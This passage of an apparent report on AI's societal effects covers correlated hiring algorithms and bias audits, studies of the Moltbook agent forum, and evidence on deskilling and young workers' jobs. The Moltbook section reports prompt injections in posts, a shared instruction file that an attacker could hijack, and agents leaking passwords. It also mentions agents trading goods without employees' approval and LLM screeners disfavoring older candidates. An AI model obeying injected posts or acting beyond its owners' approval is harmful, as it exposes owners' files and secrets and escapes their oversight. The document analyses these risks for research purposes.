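| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate / White rate |
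|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 45% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Warehouse worker | 65% | 60% | 1.08 |
| Both together | 55% | 60% | 0.92 |

The analyst position fails the four-fifths test, but the pooled figures pass because the warehouse position favors Black applicants. That offset does not help a Black applicant who wants to be an analyst.

The analyst result also has to be statistically significant. The usual test is

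z = (difference in rates) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m))

where p is the selection rate for both groups combined, and n and m are the numbers of applicants in each group. A value of at least 1.96 counts as significant. With 400 people in each group, z is 4.2. With only 40 in each, the same percentages give 1.3, which could easily be chance.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test, or 10.62%. That figure includes a correction that limits false alarms from running many tests. Without the correction, the share was 17.6%. About 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants,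 5.32% of positions showed adverse impact, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

These results are surprising because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, and the games did not ask about race. The true extent of adverse impact may be greater, since about 60% of applicants did not give their race and many positions had too few who did. But adverse impact does not prove illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a procedure by showing that it is job-related, and Bommasani and colleagues could not test how well the games predicted performance.

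New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but the city's worked example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. An auditor who followed that example could pass a vendor whose models would fail if audited individually.

The federal rule may not last. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the 1978 guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to the National Law Review, the federal employment commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers could still be liable for neutral policies that disproportionately affect a protected group. Researchers can keep calculating impact ratios whatever the ratios' legal standing.

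### Rejected for every position

An auditor can find adverse impact by examining one position at a time. To find systemic rejection, where a person is turned down everywhere they apply, the auditor has to track each applicant across positions. The pymetrics records allow this because each applicant had a permanent anonymous number.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. The 4% falls between the extremes in the earlier example of ten employers, which were 0.01% for independent decisions and 40% for identical ones.

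Bommasani and colleagues calculated a baseline for how often an applicant would be rejected from every position by chance. Suppose Alice applies to three positions, which reject shares r, s and t of their applicants. The baseline replaces her with three people chosen independently at random, one for each position. The probability that all three are rejected is r × s × t. If real applicants are rejected from all three positions more often than this, the excess must come from the models agreeing about the same person.

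If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants, the baseline would be about 3% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The study's baseline instead uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was significantly higher than that baseline for every number of applications.

The result for four applications is more reliable than the striking one for ten because it is based on far more people. About 84% of applicants applied only once, and 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is only about 21 people. 35,712 people applied to four positions, and some 3,600 of them received no recommendation. The study also counts positions rather than employers, and some people may have applied to several positions at one company.

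The models could be expected to agree, because twelve of the games were the same for every position and a few employers shared a model. Pymetrics also reused a person's results for 330 days, so one bad performance could affect every application it screened during that time.

But agreement beyond chance is not necessarily a fault. Ten careful recruiters would also all reject a candidate who couldn't do the work. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't say how many of these rejections were mistakes.

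Bommasani and colleagues tried to show that ordinary hiring works differently by reanalyzing an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored closely matched the baseline. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that would lead independent employers to agree. They also rarely sent the same résumé to several jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat similar résumés as one person. A better comparison would follow real applicants to employers that use different screening methods.

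### Every applicant through every model

People who received no recommendations might simply have applied for the wrong jobs. To check, Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through all 495 applicable models. This was possible because a model always gives the same score to the same gameplay, whereas a recruiter can't repeat a decision from 2019. Because the company's systems had changed, the results were usable for only 939 people.

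Everyone was recommended by at least 52 of the 495 models, or 11%. That is reassuring about the worst case, but nobody applies to 495 jobs in several industries and countries.

The researchers therefore simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models that person had faced and added every model that shared at least one applicant with those. The average list grew from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew different numbers of models at random from each list and counted how many people received no recommendation.

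If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have brought systemic rejection below 0.1%, but with the real models it took 25. Since 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person, the exact figure depends on a few applicants with very few recommendations. The extra effort is still considerable, and a recommendation only means that a recruiter may read the application.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

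Employers now also use language models to screen applicants, and models from different companies might agree less. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first set, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing among the three wrong answers would produce 33%. In the second, which covered 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

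Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when the models came from different companies. If employers all switch to more accurate models, their decisions may therefore become more similar.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions. In their simulated market, firms hiring for the same kind of job each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used one model, they would interview the same people and exclude the other 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That is far fewer, but if 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants were probably poor fits for the job.

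*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines who gets excluded. The study tested ten open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a job. The researchers varied one candidate's name to suggest race and gender, and the graduation year to suggest age. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

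| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the overall rise seems benign. Post-training made the models better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job, so they agreed more about who was stronger. The differences between groups are harder to justify. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten models had become less favorable to older candidates. A company that audited one of these models could detect that model's age bias but not tell whether its competitors' models shared it.

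The experiment probably exaggerates how completely a real applicant would be shut out. All ten models compared each candidate with the same single opponent, so someone could be "excluded" by losing to one person ten times. In a real search, the competition changes from job to job. The models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and they read short invented profiles instead of full résumés.

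### The same number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that systemic rejection is a good reason to oppose shared algorithms. Raghavan also helped prove that two firms can both lose by sharing an accurate algorithm, so he is not a committed defender of monoculture.

Their main argument is that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. If the firms hire in turn from a single ranking, the first takes the top candidate, the second takes the next, and the person ranked 90th gets the last job after 89 firms have passed them over. A shared algorithm appears to leave more people jobless only if we assume that every firm hires everyone above a fixed score, which implausibly implies that using a variety of algorithms would create more jobs.

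Kim and colleagues simulated a market with this limit, in which 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better, because the strongest candidates received many offers and could choose. Sending out more applications also helped less. Applying to all 30 firms instead of one made a person about seven times as likely to be hired when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Shared models may therefore help people who don't have time for dozens of applications. The firms did worse with a shared model and missed more of the best candidates.

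The extra wrong in using a shared algorithm may be that it denies people even a chance. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, argues that rejected applicants could reasonably object to being screened out everywhere if an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness to screening, would prevent it. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting past the screen is of little use without a job at the end, although they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. They also argue that a person who is screened out could still have had a chance, just as a team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began.

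They add that spreading chances more evenly does not necessarily make hiring fairer. Suppose fairness requires giving the stronger of two candidates a 90% chance of a job and the other a 10% chance. Giving the stronger candidate the job for certain is closer to this than tossing a coin.

A more serious complaint is that the same people may be rejected every time. If ten in every hundred people are out of work each year for a decade, the same ten could be jobless throughout, or all hundred could be jobless for one year each. The yearly unemployment rate is the same in both cases, but long unemployment damages people's finances and health. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings would change. They also note that many separate algorithms might leave out the same people year after year, especially if the algorithms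 together judged candidates more accurately.

The pymetrics system scored only gameplay and kept the results for 330 days, so a new qualification during that time would not have changed anyone's score. The strongest complaint against the system is that one measurement, which may have been wrong, could count against a person for almost a year at every employer that used it. The study can't show how often this kept people out of work because it did not record who was eventually hired, whether by a pymetrics client or by another employer.

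Hedden and Raghavan also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group. That would be true if the algorithm ranked everyone in the group last. But separate algorithms can also leave a group jobless, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second may never be hired. Bias might be easier to find and correct with one algorithm. The results on age also suggest that buying from ten different companies may not produce ten independent judgments.

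They find two objections about information more persuasive. One is that different evaluators together notice more than a single evaluator would. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate. A single algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did even better, but someone would have to pay to collect them all.

Hedden and Raghavan's other objection, which they consider perhaps the strongest, is that employers who all follow one ranking may never try the people it underrates, and so never discover the mistake. They modeled this as a repeated choice between two options with unknown payoffs. When everyone shared information and chose whatever looked best so far, an early run of bad luck could make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups were more likely to keep trying both, and society more often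 learned which was better. Both objections concern how well hiring works overall, so they would apply even if the number of rejected people stayed the same.

### What access the study required

Other common methods could not have produced these results. Researchers who study one employer can't see what happened to its applicants elsewhere. Researchers who send out invented résumés see the replies but not the algorithms. Bommasani and colleagues needed a company with many clients to share scores linked by person and then rerun its old models.

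The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company review a paper for 30 days before publication and remove confidential information. The company could not block or change the findings, but it could start fixing problems during the review and have the paper say so. The researchers' access ended on December 31, 2025. They could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end, so outsiders can't recheck the results without a new agreement.

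Few vendors are likely to volunteer their records after seeing what researchers found in this one's, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the EU does for the largest online platforms. Large US employers already report workforce demographics to the government every year, but only as totals, so nobody can use those reports in place of vendor records to follow an applicant from one company to the next.

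## Observations of a public network of AI agents

The hiring study depended on one company's permission to use its records, but anyone could download most of what AI agents wrote on Moltbook, a public forum that opened in late January 2026. As on the discussion site Reddit, users post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. On Moltbook the users are agents, and people are meant only to watch. Researchers could observe a large population of agents there that no experimenter had set up.

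### How Moltbook worked

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, the same personal agent that had turned passing preferences into permanent rules in tests of its memory. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) explains that an owner installed a set of Moltbook instructions, which told the agent to fetch another file from the site's server at regular intervals and follow the steps in it. The agent would check the feed, perhaps write a comment or post, and stop until the next visit. Agents visited every few hours at first, then every 30 minutes from February 5.

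Within days the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Some discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism or published manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained login keys for 1.5 million agents and about 35,000 email addresses, and that Wiz's researchers edited a live post. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site had no way to tell whether an account belonged to an AI agent or to a person with a script. Moltbook fixed the database faults by February 1, within hours of Wiz's first report.

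Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed price and hired its founders, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted roughly 10,000 new posts a day on the forum in early October, although the number of agents active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000.

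### Familiar crowds, few conversations

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents over eight months. Much of this activity resembled that of human communities. A few posts attracted enormous discussions, while most attracted little. Interest in posts also faded at a rate familiar from human communities. A ten-hour-old post gained comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old one.

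On Reddit, upvotes rise in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook they rose in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79. A Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments as another therefore had only about six times as many upvotes.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, warns that large-scale patterns like these also arise in non-social systems. For example, a feed that puts new and popular posts first could concentrate comments on a few recent posts even if the agents ignored one another. Holtz therefore checked whether agents answered each other and found that 93.5% of comments in the first three and a half days received no reply.

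Several studies also measured reciprocity. A comment by agent A on agent B's post creates a link from A to B, which is reciprocal if B has also commented on something by A. The table includes results from *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) and *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

| Study | Period covered | Active accounts | Reciprocal links |
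|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 6,159 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | 15,083 | About 1% |
| Li | 14 days | 55,932 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | 33 days | 148,335 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | 120,852 | 3.3% |

Holtz's figure is probably higher partly because it includes replies to comments, whereas Price and colleagues counted only comments on posts. The site was also much smaller in its first days, so two agents were more likely to meet again.

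Zerhoudi and colleagues compare the 3.3% reciprocity rate they found on Moltbook with 22% to 60% on human platforms, but the 22% refers to Twitter accounts that follow each other, which takes less effort than writing a comment. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between comments on Moltbook and comments on Reddit, and also finds substantially more two-way exchange among people. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that authors on Moltbook commented in only 8.6% of their own discussions, compared with roughly 30% to 40% on Reddit.

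### One file for every agent

One possible reason agents were absent from the discussions under their own posts is that, until about March 1, the file they fetched from Moltbook did not tell them to check for replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files and compared agents' behavior before and after six changes to them.

Strict limits had the clearest effect. After the site restricted what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 33 to 4. General advice to upvote good posts had little visible effect. When upvoting became an explicit step in March, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

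The March version also told agents not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the whole fall to that instruction, but this is doubtful. Daily posts had jumped from about 12,000 to 32,000 after another change the week before, so part of the fall may have been the end of that surge. No group of agents kept the old file for comparison.

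Even so, these changes reveal a hazard that testing one agent would miss. A tester could see that the agent follows whatever the file contains, but not that many thousands of others follow the same file. Anyone who took control of the file could give them all a harmful instruction within half an hour.

### Rewards, norms and socialization

Feng and colleagues found that agents responded to social rewards. They calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. Agents tended to post more after that post than before it, especially the popular agents. However, Moltbook had its largest audience near the start, so an agent's most upvoted post might have come early even if votes had no influence on how much the agent posted.

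Feng and colleagues also found that agents enforced norms. On February 9, automated commands for creating a cryptocurrency token made up 96% of all posts. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 886 posts discussed this spam, and 305 of them were complaints.

Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found no evidence that agents enforced norms. The two studies use "enforcement" in different senses. Agents did complain, but they rarely used downvotes, which could have pushed unwanted content down the feed. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. Daily cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83% after the site's instructions banned them, but other posting fell too, so cryptocurrency's share of posts there dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

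*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether contact with other agents changed what an agent wrote. The average content of posts stabilized quickly, but individual posts stayed varied. Agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and no agent had a lasting influence on the rest.

This seems to contradict another result in *MoltNet*, that agents moved away from their stated personalities after receiving many upvotes. But agents did so during their first week anyway, so votes may not be the cause. The connection between posts and stated personalities was also already weak. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings of a post and a personality would exceed, and only 5.8% of the real pairings exceeded it.

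Communities on Moltbook developed distinct ways of writing. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which uses a 100-day archive of 179,062 agents, attributes this to the kinds of agents each community attracted, not to agents learning from their neighbors.

In controlled experiments, by contrast, groups of agents have converged on shared conventions. Agents on Moltbook may have met the same partners too rarely to do the same, or may not have remembered them. Researchers disagree about whether the agents had memories. Li, Li and Zhou list memory among the platform's features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues write that agents kept no memories between sessions. Owners could configure their agents differently, and outsiders can't see the settings.

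### Separating agents from their owners

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used the timing of posts to separate human influence from the agents' own behavior. An agent that visits on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who prompts it by hand will do so at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

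Li measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by their average. Intervals of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1, while intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a value above 1. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

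Li then traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. The first posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism came from irregular accounts. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's own instructions.

However, timing is a poor guide to who is posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents and found that 99 had irregular timing, but they typically acted again in less than four minutes, far too fast for a person. Interruptions can also make a scheduled agent look irregular. An agent that posted every four hours for a week, except during the 44 hours when Moltbook was offline in early February, would score about 1.3 if the calculation included the gap. Conversely, a person can easily write posts and have a script publish them on schedule.

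Li tried to validate the method using that shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li interprets as people returning first. But the paper contradicts this when it explains a high share of regular agents over the following days, claiming that these agents needed no reconnecting and came back before the people did.

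The 54.8% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of human involvement. There is better evidence that people created some of the famous material. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

A few operators can also distort the data without writing anything by hand. Four accounts produced almost a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on February 5. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A researcher who treated the four accounts' comments as typical of AI agents would mostly be measuring one spam campaign.

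### Hubs and risky instructions

*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) maps who commented on whose posts among 39,924 accounts. A core of 0.9% of the accounts, or about 360, had a large share of the connections. The network mostly held together when the researchers deleted random accounts from their map, but it was highly vulnerable to the loss of the best-connected ones.

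An attacker who took over a few central accounts could reach much of the network, but a moderator could also contain a problem by suspending them. One account had written more than 120,000 comments. Some of the most active accounts were probably spammers, and removing them would improve the network. The network map can't show whether agents believed or acted on what they read.

The same problem limits research on whether agents pass risky instructions to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a study by Manik and Wang in which about 18% of 39,026 posts contained language that encouraged an action, while toxic replies were rare. Most of this language could be harmless, such as a suggestion to try a new tool. Li cites a more worrying finding from the Simula Research Laboratory that 2.6% of Moltbook's content contained prompt injections.

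Neither figure shows how many agents obeyed. OpenClaw can read and change files on its owner's computer, so an agent might follow a malicious post without writing anything on Moltbook. To find out, researchers would need records from the owners' computers. Wiz did find private messages in which agents had shared passwords for OpenAI's services, which is evidence that they handled secrets carelessly.

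### What observation adds to simulation

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy and a large, complex population, and that no existing system has all four. Agents in simulated markets have clear objectives, but there are usually only a few agents. Moltbook had the scale, but its agents had little to gain or lose, and nobody knows how autonomous they were.

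Observation is valuable mainly because real owners do things that experimenters would not think to include in a simulation. Owners on this network gave their agents different models and personalities, flooded the site with token commands and attacked one another's agents.

Researchers who only observe a network can't control its conditions, so they can't rerun February on Moltbook with a different instruction file. The studies also aren't fully independent, because they all describe one site and most cover the same few weeks. If several find low reciprocity, that confirms the measurement but doesn't show that agents elsewhere would behave the same way.

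A platform's owner could recover some of this control by randomizing small changes. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention an experiment on a site used by humans in which one randomly assigned upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. The same experiment on Moltbook would test the effect of social rewards much better than comparing posts before and after an agent's greatest success.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* combined real stakes with some experimental control. Claude agents bought and sold employees' belongings in a chat channel without asking the employees to approve the deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged goods based on only one of them. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and the deals were worth more than $4,000 in total, or about $22 per deal.

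In markets that mixed two models, sellers represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage, which becomes visible only when someone compares prices across many deals. The experiment was small, and all the participants worked for the company that made the agents.

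Much larger networks may follow. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants billions of the company's Muse agents to work together. Meta could record each agent's model and instructions and test changes on a random sample of agents, but outsiders would again depend on the company for the data.

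## Long-run data on skills, jobs and shared knowledge

Researchers who study slow societal effects usually can't run randomized experiments, as the owner of an agent network can by changing the instructions of a random sample of agents. Nobody can make a random half of a country's law firms use AI for ten years, for example. Researchers usually have to compare records from before and after AI arrived, then work out what else changed in the meantime.

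### Comparisons without an experiment

A before-and-after comparison is the simplest method. If doctors found growths in 28% of patients before their hospital introduced AI and 22% afterward, AI may have made them less careful, but the hospital may also have started to see healthier patients, or the second period may have fallen in a busy winter. Any other change over the same period confounds the comparison because it could also explain the drop.

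Difference-in-differences removes some of these explanations by adding a group that AI affected less:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group)

The table shows employment of Americans aged 22 to 25, indexed to 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The figures come from a payroll study that ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

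| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI | 100 | 89 | −11 |
| Less exposed to AI | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Difference | 0 | −21 | −21 |

A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 11 points. If the exposed occupations would otherwise have grown like the others, the loss is 21 points (89 instead of 110), or 19% of employment.

This comparison relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A recession that hit both groups equally would cancel out, but a rise in interest rates that hurt software companies more than restaurants would not. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, although this doesn't prove that they would have continued to.

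The comparison group can also change because of AI. Suppose each group has 100 workers and five move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. The groups now have 95 and 105, so the method gives a loss of ten although nobody is out of work.

### Doctors working without their AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and afterward used it for some examinations but not others. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

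*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarizes a study of doctors' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterward, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so if AI caused the fall, long experience did not protect them from deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on a machine.

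The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't rule out seasonal changes or differences between patients. The second group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but that should have raised the detection rate. Zhou's more serious concerns are that the paper did not fully explain how patients came to be examined without AI, and did not report how long doctors spent looking. Even a skilled doctor finds less when hurrying. The study also doesn't show that patients were harmed. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients in the first period and eight in the second.

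The strongest challenge comes from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimeters across.

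| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' apparent lasting gain mostly reflects which of them performed the later examinations, and it disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues compared each doctor with their own earlier record.

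The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31%, with a confidence interval from 11% to 47%. For experienced doctors in Norway, the interval for polyps ran from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so a fall of 15% is consistent with both studies. The Norwegian measure leaves out small growths, which an inattentive doctor might be most likely to miss. Experienced doctors there also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

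*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study, by Okumura and colleagues, a "reassuring signal." The Polish result is therefore a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI generally makes them worse.

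A single doctor would struggle to notice a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the doctor would need about 820 unaided examinations before AI was introduced and 820 after, which would take about four years at 400 examinations a year.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The employment figures in the earlier table come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in August 2025. The researchers used monthly records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers at a fixed set of US firms. By their current measure, the gap for young workers was 15% when they first reported it and had reached 19% by June 2026.

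Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses from AI. In the more exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, with no sign that firms dismissed more. The researchers also found no meaningful change in how often young people moved from exposed to less exposed jobs.

Two details suggest that AI contributed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mostly use it to help with their own work. They were also sharpest in the states with the most AI use per worker. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the declines.

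They report several reasons for caution:

- Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then lost ground, so part of the decline since 2020 only reversed that boom. However, their relative position was back at its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and kept falling.
- When the analysis accounts for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 points to 9. Education is hard to separate from AI exposure, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.
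- Between 2022 and 2024, this gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large national survey, where it could easily have been zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, offer the main rival explanation. They used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each group of occupations. The risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and leveled off after its release. The relative rise closely followed interest rates. After they accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

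Insurance claims are a poor way to detect a fall in hiring, though, because a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later entered exposed occupations at lower rates than earlier graduates, and this gap also opened before ChatGPT's release. But their data on new jobs end in December 2024, and the payroll gap has widened since.

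In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already replied to the argument about interest rates. They argue that rates affect employment overall but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their latest analysis, accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap unchanged. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

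*You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker, falls between these positions. It uses government records that link workers to employers. In the industries and states most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Hiring fell as soon as ChatGPT came out, which is surprisingly early if firms were handing work to AI, because few could have reorganized by then.

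Young graduates do not seem to be unemployed in unusual numbers. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This can fit with the payroll result because graduates who take jobs outside their chosen field, such as an aspiring programmer who now manages a shop, still count as employed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, and total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%.

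AI probably caused part of the gap. The main evidence is that the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and that experienced workers in the same occupations did not fall behind. The evidence doesn't support attributing all 19% to AI. It is also too early to measure the effect that would matter most in the law firm example, a shortage of experienced people, because the juniors whom firms did not hire in 2024 would not have reached mid-career until around 2040.

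### More successful scientists, fewer topics

Experiments have found that AI can improve each person's writing while making a group's writing more alike. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar pattern in 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI, ranging from older statistical methods to chatbots.

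Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Those who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years sooner. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted papers into embeddings and calculated how wide an area a batch of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests more scientists were working separately on the same popular problem.

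This is probably because AI works best where data are plentiful. Hao and colleagues found that scientists' use of AI on a topic was closely related to the amount of data available, but not to the topic's funding or earlier impact. A question about the origin of life, which has little data, would then attract less attention than one about protein shapes.

These figures compare papers that use AI with papers that don't, so they do not show that science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. If they were all additional work, the full range of topics would be at least as wide as before. Science narrows only if researchers leave other topics to work on the data-rich ones, and testing for that would require following the same scientists before and after they adopted AI. Ambitious scientists may also adopt new tools sooner, which would explain some of the success of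 those who use AI. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause.

The most direct challenge comes from *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), which found that papers that used AI were more novel and more cited, although the benefit depended heavily on how scientists used it. This is compatible with a narrower range of topics, because papers could each combine ideas in a new way and still all be about protein shapes.

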